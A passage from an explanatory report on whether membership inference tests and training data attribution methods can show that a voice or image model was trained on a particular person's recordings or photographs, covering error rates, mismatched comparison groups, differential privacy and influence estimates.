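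In general, if π is the share of suspected uses that are real, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of positive results that are correct is

TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

A positive result is much stronger when other evidence already suggests that the person's data was used. If a contract, an invoice or a former employee's testimony puts the probability of use at 50 percent before the test, the same formula raises it to about 99 percent after a positive speaker-level test and 97 percent after a positive record-level test. Membership tests are therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to screening thousands of voices against a model.

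### Which voices and recordings are easiest to detect

The speaker-level test improves with more recordings of the person. With one recording, its AUC was about 0.87, and it found about 47 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. It found about 82 percent with three recordings and about 95 percent with seven to nine, after which it stopped improving. Public figures can easily supply nine recordings.

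Extra recordings mainly reduce the number of missed members. In the example above, finding 95 percent of members instead of 85 percent would only raise the share of positive results that were correct from 46 to 49 percent. Reducing false positives would help much more. If the test still found 85 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of its positive results would be correct. But it would probably find fewer members at such a strict threshold, and measuring a rate that low would take many more than 50 speakers.

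The speaker-level test worked better on men's voices than on women's, finding 88.1 percent of male members and 83.3 percent of female members at a 1 percent false positive rate. Cai and colleagues suggest that women's voices vary more within the group, which makes members harder to separate from non-members. Scores were also higher on British Dialect than on VCTK for all three models, possibly because distinctive accents leave a clearer trace. If so, the test would give better evidence to a performer with an unusual voice than to one with an ordinary voice.

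The record-level test works much better on some recordings than on others. At the same false positive rate, it found 40.6 percent of members among recordings with less than a fifth silence, but only 12.9 percent among those with more than three fifths. It also did better on recordings longer than five seconds and on those with many high-frequency sounds, such as "s" and "f", which are hard for speech models to reproduce. It therefore makes sense for someone with several leaked messages to start with a long one that has few pauses.

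The two tests also depend on different parts of the model. In CosyVoice2, a language model generates a sequence of coded sound units, and an acoustic decoder turns the sequence into speech. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the decoder, the speaker-level test still worked almost perfectly, but the record-level AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.685. When they fine-tuned only the language model, the speaker-level AUC fell from 0.980 to 0.728, and the record-level AUC fell less, to 0.818. The decoder thus seems to learn what a person sounds like, and the language model seems to learn how they spoke particular sentences. Standard fine-tuning of XTTS-v2 leaves its acoustic decoder unchanged, which may explain why the speaker-level test was weakest on that model.

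Each of these models was trained on many speakers. A commercial clone, such as Alania-2's, is usually trained on one person, often for a much shorter time. Cai and colleagues did not test this case, so their error rates may not apply to it.

### Image models fine-tuned on one person

Researchers have tested the single-person case more directly for images. On sharing sites such as Civitai, users publish small adapters that make a public image generator draw a particular celebrity. Their labels are often missing or misleading, and an adapter may respond only to a made-up word that its maker hasn't disclosed. An auditor who looks for the celebrity's face by prompting the model may therefore never see it.

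Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, avoid generating pictures altogether. Their method works on diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. The auditor adds known noise ε to a photograph of the person, which gives a noisy picture x_t. The fine-tuned model and the original public model each predict the noise, and the auditor compares their errors:

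Δ = ‖ε_fine-tuned(x_t) − ε‖² − ‖ε_original(x_t) − ε‖²

A low or negative Δ means that fine-tuning made the model better at restoring this photograph. Some photographs are easier to restore than others, and subtracting the original model's error removes most of that effect. The auditor measures Δ for about ten photographs, each with several amounts of noise. Software trained on results for other people then checks whether the values for this person stand out.

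The unknown trigger word is a problem here too, because the prompt strongly affects predictions when the picture is very noisy. At those noise levels, the method restores the original weights in the layers that combine the prompt with the picture. An automatic caption then works nearly as well as the real prompt.

Yuan and colleagues first tested 50 models that they had each fine-tuned on one celebrity. The test photographs had not been used to train the models. The test was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best method that generated pictures and classified them. On 50 more models, which responded to a trigger word unrelated to the celebrity, the test was right 94 percent of the time. They then tested 174 celebrity models from Civitai, each with photographs of the right celebrity and with unrelated pictures, and the test was right 93.97 percent of the time. The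 precision and recall they report work out to 162 correct detections and 9 false alarms, each out of 174.

A false positive rate of about 5 percent is still high for an accusation. If 1 in 100 suspected models was actually fine-tuned on the person's data, only about 15 percent of positive results would be correct. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. The comparison pictures were not chosen to look like the celebrity, so the false positive rate for lookalikes is unknown.

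The test also measures something slightly different from the speaker-level test. It shows whether the model has learned to draw the person, but not which photographs it learned from. A model fine-tuned entirely on AI-generated pictures of a celebrity would presumably test positive. The test may be enough for a site that bans such models, but a photographer who claims that someone used their pictures needs an image-level test.

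Pang and Wang (2023), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, describe a membership test that requires only queries to the model. The auditor gives the model a photograph's caption, generates several pictures, and measures how similar they are to the photograph. A classifier trained on shadow models then uses these similarities to predict whether the photograph was in the fine-tuning data. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.95 on three datasets, one of them a collection of celebrity faces. By default, though, the models were trained on just 100 images, with 500 passes through the set, which makes memorisation very likely.

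*Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models* (Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli, 2025) tests whether a whole set of photographs was in a model's training data, using staff portraits from two Danish universities. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the model's outputs from other face pictures, then used it to judge whether the portraits belonged to the training set. The test required only queries to the model, and it worked better when the portraits carried a university logo. The researchers warn that their results do not apply to models that have not been fine-tuned.

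*Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) presents a more recent image-level test that detects membership earlier in fine-tuning than older methods. The auditor must be able to feed noisy images directly into the model, which services that only return finished images don't allow.

Identity tests get harder when a model learns from thousands of people. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) trained face generators on two public collections, then measured how consistently the models reconstructed eight photographs of a person. With full access to the weights, the best AUC was 0.90 on the smaller collection (about 13,000 photographs) and 0.74 on the larger one (about 200,000). These figures are less certain because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of whether the same people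 could appear in both the training and the comparison photographs.

### Why a negative result does not prove absence

A test can miss data that a developer used. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 percent chance that the developer used a person's recordings. A negative result from the speaker-level test on CosyVoice2 would lower that chance to 13 percent. A negative result from the record-level test would lower it only to 42 percent, so the auditor would have learned very little.

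The developer can also make detection harder, deliberately or not. Cai and colleagues tried several changes to training and the reference clip. The table compares the results with those for the standard CosyVoice2 model fine-tuned on VCTK. "Found" is the share of members correctly identified at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Change | Speaker-level AUC | Speakers found | Record-level AUC | Recordings found |
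|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50,000 training steps) | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| Only 2,500 training steps | 0.789 | 18.8% | 0.692 | 3.9% |
| Early stopping, to limit memorisation | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
| Clearly audible noise added to the reference clip | 0.923 | 55.9% | 0.808 | 12.6% |
| Reference clip cut to its first fifth | 0.695 | 2.4% | 0.657 | 6.5% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
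| Differentially private training, ε = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |

Shortening the reference clip stops the auditor from querying the model properly but doesn't change the model's weights. A service that shortens long clips to save computing time could accidentally cause the same failure.

Differentially private training works on the weights. At each step, the software limits how far any one training example can move them, then adds random noise. The parameter ε describes the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, the guarantee implies that no test for a single example can do better than

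TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

For ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, so at a false positive rate of 1 percent a test could in theory still find up to 55 percent of members. For ε = 10, the limit is above 100 percent, so it rules out nothing. In both cases, the tests did no better than guessing. The added noise was enough to defeat these tests, but the guarantee does not rule out a better one. In its standard form, the guarantee also covers one recording at a time, so it protects a speaker with hundreds of recordings in the training set less than the formula suggests.

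The same kind of training also defeated Pang and Wang's test on images. Without information from the developer, an auditor who gets a negative result therefore can't tell whether the person's data were absent or the training hid them. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that a negative result does not prove an example was excluded from training.

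The speaker-level score measures how closely the model imitates a person, so an AUC near 0.5 after private training means that the model imitated the people it trained on no better than it imitated others. Someone who fine-tunes a model to get a better clone of one performer would therefore gain almost nothing from training it privately. Private training makes more sense for a developer who wants many voices to improve a model in general, though Cai and colleagues note that it usually lowers the quality of the speech. A performer's recordings could be in such a developer's training set and leave too little trace for these tests to find.

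## Membership tests on large pretrained models and the problem of the comparison group

Most people whose recordings or photographs help train a generative model appear in its pretraining data, along with thousands or millions of others. Membership tests work much worse on pretraining data than on fine-tuning data, because each person leaves a fainter trace and because an outsider can seldom find suitable data for measuring the false positive rate. A more sensitive test would not solve the second problem.

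### Why the trace is faint

Because training reduces a model's average error, each recording affects the weights less as the training set grows. In Alania-2, the average real speaker accounts for about 1 in 20,000 parts of the real speech, or 1 in 200,000 parts of all the training speech. In a professional clone, all the training speech comes from the customer. Pretraining may also use each item only once or a few times, while the fine-tuned models in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* were trained on each picture about 32 to 123 times, judging by the published training settings.

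The researchers used that paper's method, LoFIT, on both kinds of model, which allows a direct comparison. As in the test by Yuan and colleagues, the model predicts the noise added to a picture, first with the picture's own caption and then with other captions. LoFIT then checks whether moving the first prediction slightly towards one of the others would reduce its error. If so, the model has not fitted the picture and caption closely, which suggests that it did not train on them.

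LoFIT's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.98 on nine fine-tuned models, but only 0.602 for pictures from the pretraining data of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of non-members, it correctly flagged 10.1 percent of members, about twice as many as random guessing. This is the best current result for a large pretrained image model on a carefully matched comparison. Most older methods had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56.

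### What a false positive rate has to measure

A high score is evidence of training only if the test would rarely give such a score to the same person's data when the developer had not used them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, put this formally. Let x be the person's data, D₀ the training set without x, T(f, x) the test's score for model f, and S the range of scores that count as positive. The false positive rate is then

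FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D₀

The probability is over all the models the developer might have produced by training without x. Researchers can estimate it for their own small models by training many of them. Outsiders don't have a large commercial model's training set or exact training procedure, and even if they did, retraining would cost too much.

Auditors therefore usually keep the one existing model and test it on other data that the developer cannot have used. This measures the test's false positive rate on those data, which can differ from its rate on the item in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that was not trained on an item x but, through some accident of training, has a 50 percent chance of reproducing it perfectly, and never does so for any other item outside its training data. The test's false positive rate for x would be 50 percent, but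 auditors who measured it on the other items would get zero.

Even as an average, the estimate is valid only if the other data resemble x in everything except membership. In an example from language models, *WildTrace* (2026) compared groups of texts that were all absent from the training data under test. The membership scores still separated mathematics from other tasks, with an AUC of 0.88 against coding and 0.95 against question answering. If the mathematics texts had been the supposed members, the test would have appeared to detect membership very well.

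Published evaluations of image models sometimes draw members and non-members from different collections. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) took its members from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and its non-members from COCO, a collection of photographs. A test could score well by telling the two collections apart, without detecting membership.

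### Guessing membership without the model

One way to check for this problem is to use a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the data without using the model under test. If it does as well as the membership test, the test's success is not evidence that the model memorized anything. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran this check on Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. Both models take audio as input and produce text about it, so neither can clone a voice. Their developers have published the training data, so researchers know which recordings were in it.

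The membership test has the model write a transcript or description of a clip, then measures the model's confidence in each word. Confidence should be higher for clips the model trained on. Dong and colleagues used a simple classifier to combine seven measures of confidence into one score. These included the average probability of the words, the probability of the least likely words, and the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices.

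They ran the test on eight public datasets: five of speech, two of everyday sounds and one of musical notes. The members were clips from each dataset's official training portion, and the non-members came from its test portion. The blind baselines were equally simple classifiers. One used file information such as duration and size, one used the words, and one used acoustic features such as pitch, loudness and the balance of frequencies. The table gives the AUC for each.

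| Dataset | Membership test, Audio Flamingo 3 | Membership test, Music Flamingo | Blind: file information | Blind: words | Blind: acoustics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
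| CochlScene (sounds) | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
| Clotho (sounds) | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |
| NSynth (notes) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the membership test for Audio Flamingo 3 reached 0.938. The acoustic baseline, which doesn't use the model, reached 0.998, and file information alone separated the two groups perfectly. The membership scores correlated strongly with the acoustic baseline's scores (0.78), so the test was probably detecting the same differences between recordings. When Dong and colleagues compared training clips from Clotho with training clips from SPGISpeech, the test separated them perfectly, although both groups were members.

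The membership test scored close to 0.5 on SPGISpeech and Clotho, the only datasets where every blind baseline also scored close to 0.5. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models keep little trace of individual clips. This seems right for these measures of confidence, but only one of the two datasets consists of speech, and a better test might find more.

The GigaSpeech result is harder to interpret. The membership test beat all three blind baselines by at least 0.087, which may mean that the models memorised some of the clips. But the two portions of GigaSpeech follow different transcription standards, and Dong and colleagues did not report a blind baseline that combined all three kinds of information. Such a baseline might have closed the gap.

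### Replacing the original voice

Dong and colleagues also investigated what the models had memorized. They took the four datasets they considered relatively clean (VoxPopuli, SPGISpeech, Clotho and NSynth) and replaced the audio with silence or random noise. For the two speech datasets, they also used CosyVoice2 to generate speech from the transcripts in a few standard voices. For Clotho, they generated new sounds from the captions.

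The AUC changed most clearly on VoxPopuli, where the synthetic voices lowered it from 0.620 to 0.484 for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.681 to 0.498 for Music Flamingo. Silence and noise lowered it to between 0.516 and 0.539. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models memorize a particular person saying particular words, but not the words or the sound separately. If so, someone might be able to learn from a model who said what, even if it never repeated a transcript.

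The experiment does not establish this, because VoxPopuli's training and test recordings sound different, as its acoustic baseline of 0.667 shows. Synthetic speech removes the original microphone, room and background noise along with the speaker's voice. The AUC would therefore fall towards 0.5 even if the model remembered nothing and the test had only detected recording conditions. NSynth has the same weakness, with an acoustic baseline of 0.627, and contains no voices. On SPGISpeech, whose training and test recordings are well matched, there was almost no signal to begin with, and the AUC for Audio Flamingo 3 went from 0.519 to 0.498.

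One result does favour the claim. The membership scores on VoxPopuli hardly correlated with the acoustic baseline's scores (0.07 and 0.08), so the test may have detected something other than recording conditions. But it could instead have detected acoustic differences that the baseline's features missed. A more convincing experiment would change the speaker in each recording but keep the background, then rerun the blind baseline on the altered clips.

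### Large image models

LoFIT's result of 0.602 came from comparing members, which were captioned pictures from the LAION data that trained Stable Diffusion, with non-members from a later crawl of the web. At first, the members' captions fitted their pictures better, and this difference alone, with no membership test, gave an AUC of 0.668. To make the comparison fair, the researchers selected members and non-members whose captions fitted equally well, which lowered that AUC to 0.503.

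Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, describe a test called SD-MIA that needs only the pictures a model generates. The auditor rewords a picture's caption, generates pictures from the original and reworded captions, and compares them with the picture in question. If the model trained on that picture, small changes to the caption should affect this comparison less, because the model has learned to connect similar captions with the picture. Qi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.66 to 0.67 on four versions of Stable Diffusion.

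*Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* includes a rerun of SD-MIA on version 1.5. The AUC was 0.611 with all the non-members and 0.571 with only the matched ones. The same test had an AUC of 0.635 when separating the non-members the researchers had kept from those they had discarded. It was therefore better at distinguishing two groups of pictures that were both absent from the training data than at telling members from matched non-members.

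Qi and colleagues also tried SD-MIA on three commercial systems, DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and found that it beat earlier black-box methods. They treated LAION pictures as members and Flickr photographs released since January 2025 as non-members. The companies have not published lists of their training data, so the membership of the LAION pictures is an assumption. The two groups also differ in source and date. Qi and colleagues filtered them to look alike, after which a linear classifier could distinguish them only 51.8 percent of the time. But such a classifier can easily miss a difference in how well captions fit pictures, which was the problem in the LAION data.

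### Controlled tests on audio and music

The most reliable way to avoid a mismatch is to choose the training data at random, as Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did for *AudioTrace*. They collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026, randomly chose 640, and fine-tuned three audio language models, all from before 2026, on the chosen recordings. Blind classifiers were right only 51 to 53 percent of the time. The researchers also ran standard membership tests on two of the models before fine-tuning and found AUCs of 0.48 to 0.50, as expected when no recording is yet a member.

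The AudioTrace test assumes that the owner of a recording doesn't know which questions and answers the developer paired with it in training. The auditor has the model write 30 questions about the recording and answer them, and also asks it to transcribe and describe the recording. The software measures the model's confidence in each answer and averages the two strongest signals. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of non-members, the test flagged 6 to 10 percent of members.

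With the real training questions and answers, the AUC on two of the models rose to about 0.82, and the test found more than 40 percent of members at the same threshold. Some of this signal came from the text. When Sun and colleagues added noise as loud as the recording, the AUC with the real questions was still about 0.58, while AudioTrace's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. Because the two groups matched to begin with, this fall is better evidence than the fall on VoxPopuli that the signal depended on the audio, though it does not show that the signal depended on the speaker's voice.

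These results are for fine-tuning with three passes through the data. The signal grew with repetition, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.63 as the number of passes increased to five. A recording used once in pretraining, among millions of others, should produce a weaker signal.

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, also chose the training data at random, which controls for mismatch between the groups. They tested MuseGAN, a small 2017 model that composes music as written notes. Their test had access to the part of the model that judges whether music is real, and it correctly identified 50.4 percent of the training pieces, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

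Chow and colleagues expected the test to do better on a second model, which they deliberately trained for much longer on only a tenth of the music. The test found 11 percent of the training pieces. They call this even worse than the first result, but guessing would find about 10 percent, so both results are at chance. A black-box test also did no better than guessing on single pieces. It identified the training set as a whole every time, but they made only one comparison for each saved version of the model, so each score could only be 0 or 100 percent.

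The study is weak evidence that music models in general resist membership tests. The model was old and small, and the black-box test compared pieces note by note, so two versions of the same tune in different keys would have looked unrelated.

### Whether a membership test can prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test on ordinary data can prove that a commercial model was trained on that data, however good the test becomes. They consider three ways to find a comparison group and object to each.

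Data from after the model's cutoff date are certain to be absent from training, but they may also differ from older data in other ways. A broadcaster's later recordings, for example, might involve a different microphone or co-host. Comparing data from just before and just after the cutoff removes most of this difference, but it only helps people with data from those few weeks. The developer may also have collected that source a year before the cutoff, so that even the older group was never in the training set, and published cutoff dates can be wrong.

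The third option is material that the owner never published, such as earlier drafts. Drafts usually differ from the final version, and Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing something changes the rest of the training data. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne for her hero. A model trained on everything except her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias mention him. Likewise, a well-known presenter appears in clips and parodies that other people post, and a model could learn from those without training on the original programmes.

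**Dataset inference** tries to overcome weak signals by testing many items together. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width and that the items are independent. If the AUC for a single item is AUC₁, the AUC for the average score of n items is

AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For a single-item AUC of 0.66, the formula gives 0.99 for sets of 30. Qi and colleagues measured above 0.95 for sets of that size.

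Averaging also magnifies any mismatch between the groups. SD-MIA separated two groups of non-members with an AUC of 0.635, and by the same formula, averaging over sets of 30 would raise this to 0.97. The test would then seem to detect training on pictures the model had never seen. One person's recordings are also not independent, since they share a voice and often a microphone, so using more of them would not average out these features.

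Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, make their own comparison group. They use a different kind of generator to create a variation of each picture in question, and these new pictures serve as non-members. Generated pictures have subtle artefacts, so the researchers also pass the originals through part of the same generator to give them similar ones. They then model the originals' membership scores as a mixture,

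p(s) = π · p_members(s) + (1 − π) · p_non-members(s)

and estimate π, the share of the pictures that the developer used. On one large generator, the average error was 0.058, and it was well below 0.1 on most of the five they tested. But they left out the case where π is zero. An innocent developer would be in exactly this position, so the results don't show how often the method would produce a false accusation.

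A similar idea has failed for text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), dataset inference with synthetic comparison texts was right in only 12 of 32 cases. A classifier could easily tell the real texts from the synthetic ones, and the difference between them obscured any trace of training. Most errors were failures to detect texts the model had trained on.

**Random choice before publication** gives an error rate that doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose that a presenter records 100 takes of an introduction, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. Years later, an auditor measures how well a model reproduces each take. If the developer did not train on the published take, it is no more likely than any other to come first, so the chance of a false positive is 1 in 100. In general, if the test is positive when the published item ranks among the top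 k of N, then

FPR ≤ k/N

because at most k items can be in the top k, whatever the model, and the choice was random. The takes must not differ in ways that influence what other people post, or the *Harry Potter* problem returns. Secret random marks in recordings use the same principle. Neither approach helps with recordings that are already public. Random choice also only answers the record-level question, since nobody can choose their voice at random.

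**Extraction** means getting the model to output a near-verbatim copy of the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. If a short prompt produces several sentences of a specific newspaper article, the match is very unlikely to be chance. The prompt must not contain the text being tested, though, because a model that repeats a random string on request has not revealed any training data.

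Zero-shot cloning doesn't count as extraction, because the reference clip in the request already contains the voice. To demonstrate extraction, a speech model would have to closely reproduce a known recording, including its pauses and background sounds, without being given a clip from it. Greene's argument that his voice could not be in the podcasts unless it was in the training data resembles an extraction argument. But it relies on a type of voice, which Kato's experiments suggest many people can share. A specific recording contains far more detail, too much to plausibly match by chance.

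### Voices that are easy to clone

Cai and colleagues' speaker-level test needs a comparison group of similar speakers. For a large pretrained model, auditors may have to use whatever outside speakers they can find. Some voices are also easier to clone than others.

The Voicebox experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The model retrained without ten speakers still imitated those ten better than it imitated other speakers absent from its training data, by 0.044 on average. An auditor who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that this model had trained on the ten speakers. Training on them had made only about half as much difference.

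The ten speakers came from the same collection as the rest of the training data, which may be why the retrained model imitated them better. A professional broadcaster with clean studio recordings and a common style of delivery could also be easier to imitate. If 1 percent of ordinary outsiders exceed the threshold, the false positive rate for that broadcaster could be many times higher, and an auditor could not tell this from the average.

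A similar voice in the training set could also cause a false positive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that such tests can identify the kind of data a model has memorised, but not reliably the specific examples. If Google trained its podcast host on an actor who talks like Greene, a test on Greene's recordings might well be positive.

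Auditors can partly allow for this by choosing comparison speakers with similar voices and recording conditions, and by reporting a blind baseline. They can also test the person's recordings on several models that certainly did not train on them, such as models released before the recordings were made. If the person's voice ranks among the easiest to clone on those models, a high score on the suspected model is weak evidence that it trained on the recordings.

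## Estimating how much a person's data shaped an output

Training data attribution estimates how much a person's data changed an output by comparing the actual model with a counterfactual one trained without that data. Most methods avoid training the second model, but outsiders can rarely use them without the developer's help.

Researchers often measure the difference by how well each model can reproduce the output. If ẑ is the output, P is the person's data and ℓ is the loss, then

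influence(P, ẑ) = ℓ(ẑ; θ trained without P) − ℓ(ẑ; θ)

A positive score means the model would reproduce the output less well without the person's data. A score of zero means it would do equally well, and a negative score means it would do better.

Two models trained on the same data differ slightly by chance. A careful comparison therefore requires training several models with the person's data and several without it, and checking that removing that data changes the output more than removing the same amount of randomly chosen other data.

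### Estimating influence without retraining

Training a large model again for every person in the data would cost far too much. Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Suppose that training minimised the average loss over N items. Without item z, the weights would have ended up in a slightly different place, and the shift is approximately (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ). Here ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Combining the shift with the gradient for the output gives the estimated change in the output's loss:

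influence(z, ẑ) ≈ (1/N) · ∇ℓ(ẑ; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The score is high if the weight changes that help the model reproduce z also help it reproduce ẑ. H⁻¹ amplifies changes that barely increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. TRAK, a widely used method, uses random projection to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. It then compares these lists using a weighting calculated from the whole training set, and can average the scores over several trained models. Simpler methods leave out the weighting and either multiply the two gradients together (GradDot) or measure the angle between them (Grad-Cos).

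Unlearning is more direct. The auditor trains the model a little further to undo the effect of some data while keeping the rest of its behaviour steady. The result can stand in for the counterfactual model only if the unlearning stops at the right point. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Voicebox, retraining without ten speakers lowered the similarity of their clones by 0.021, whereas unlearning lowered it by 0.539, because the researchers were trying to block those voices. An auditor who used the unlearned model as the counterfactual would have overstated the influence of the ten speakers' data by a factor of about 26.

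### Why a person's scores don't add up

Influence functions and TRAK score one training item at a time, but a person may have contributed hundreds of recordings. Adding up the scores of those recordings can give a very inaccurate estimate of the person's influence when items resemble one another. This can be demonstrated with a very small model.

Suppose that a model has a single weight w, which sets how much rasp it puts into a voice, from 0 for none to 1 for the full amount. Two people with nearly identical raspy voices contribute one recording each, and nobody else in the training set has a rasp. The loss on a raspy recording is (1 − w)², and everyone else's speech adds a small penalty for rasp, 0.1w². With n raspy recordings, training minimises

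n(1 − w)² + 0.1w²

which gives w = n / (n + 0.1). The disputed output has the full rasp, so the model's loss on it is also (1 − w)².

| Raspy recordings in training | w | Loss on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.952 | 0.002 |
| Only one | 0.909 | 0.008 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Removing either person's data alone raises the loss by 0.006, while removing both people's data raises it by 0.998. The two individual scores therefore add up to only about 1 percent of the joint effect. The influence formula gives an even lower estimate, about 0.002 per person, because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the amount of data removed.

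If a training set contains 500 similar recordings of one presenter, each recording's influence score may be close to zero because the other 499 would have been enough to produce much the same output. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of removing all 500 at once.

Grouping recordings by person still leaves a problem when two people sound alike. If Google had trained on both Greene and an actor with a similar delivery, each could score near zero because the other's recordings would have been enough to produce a similar voice. The scores would correctly measure the effect of removing either person's recordings alone, but they wouldn't be evidence that those recordings went unused.

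Adding people's scores can also overstate their combined influence. If an output needs one person's accent and another's phrasing, and the model fails as badly without one person's data as without both, each person's score equals the joint effect, so the two scores add up to twice that effect.

### Removing a whole group

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much whole groups of training pictures influenced a generated picture. Its ideal score comes from leave-one-group-out retraining, which involves training one model on all the data and, for each group, another model without that group. GUDA replaces each retrained model with a copy of the full model that has had the group unlearned.

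To unlearn a group, the software adds noise to its pictures and trains the model to restore them to similar pictures from the other groups. A second part of the training keeps the model's predictions for the other groups close to what they were. For a generated picture ẑ and group k, the score is then

GUDA_k(ẑ) = ELBO(ẑ; θ) − ELBO(ẑ; θ with k unlearned)

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, never exceeds the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a picture. Calculating that probability exactly takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, but the bound can be calculated from how well the model removes noise. Higher values are better, so the order of subtraction is the reverse of the order used for losses.

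The gap between the bound and the true value can differ between the two models, which would distort the score. Murata and colleagues checked this with retrained models and a slower estimate of the probability. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, but the most influential group was the same in both for only 68 percent of the pictures.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as cars and horses. The researchers generated 2,048 pictures and checked whether GUDA and retraining identified the same class as most influential for each one. They then repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, comparing the influence of 16 of those styles on 320 generated pictures. The table gives the share of pictures for which each method agreed with retraining, and the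 total computing time on one processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10: agreement | Time | Styles: agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min | 45.6% | 8 h 54 min |
| DAS (gradient scores, averaged over the group) | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min | – | – |
| Average similarity to the group's pictures | 66.2% | under 1 min | 33.8% | under 1 min |
| TRAK (scores summed over the group) | 11.8% | 30 h 58 min | – | – |
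| Unlearning the generated picture | – | – | 4.7% | 158 h 33 min |
| Guessing | 10% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Retraining | – | 207 h 47 min | – | 46 h 8 min |

On CIFAR-10, GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining, but it was only about five times faster on the styles, where retraining meant only repeating the fine-tuning. Its lead over DAS was about 22 pictures out of 2,048. Averaged item scores can evidently work well when groups are as distinct as cars and horses, but they are sensitive to the settings. Using the median instead of the average lowered DAS's agreement to 65.5 percent, and changing one technical constant lowered it to 29.3 percent.

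Simple similarity also estimates influence better than one might expect for a method that uses no information about the model. Most generated pictures of horses are partly shaped by photographs of horses, so resemblance is a decent guess at influence. It would be a much worse guess for a voice that resembles several people in the training set.

The style results cover only the influence of the fine-tuning pictures. Each comparison model started from the same public version of Stable Diffusion, which may have learned something similar to the missing style during pretraining. A low score for a style therefore doesn't mean the model could have drawn the picture without ever seeing that kind of art.

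Applying GUDA to a person would be harder because the groups would be much smaller. A CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training set, whereas the average real speaker in Alania-2 supplied about 1 part in 200,000 of the training speech. Removing so little speech might change the loss by less than the chance variation between training runs. Murata and colleagues trained only one comparison model per class, so their results don't show how large that variation is. Someone would also have to find every recording of the person, although GUDA can tolerate some mistakes. When the researchers deliberately put 5 percent of the pictures in the wrong class, GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 72.7 to 67.3 percent.

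### Sony's method for music

The software can make the model unlearn the output instead of the training data, then check which training items the model reproduces less well. This takes one round of unlearning per output, however many people contributed to the training set. The influence formula gives a reason to expect this reversal to work, because swapping the training item and the output leaves the result unchanged.

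Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied this idea at Sony AI, the company's research division. They trained a model that turns text prompts into music on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours in all. To unlearn a generated track ẑ, they take a single step that raises the model's loss on it:

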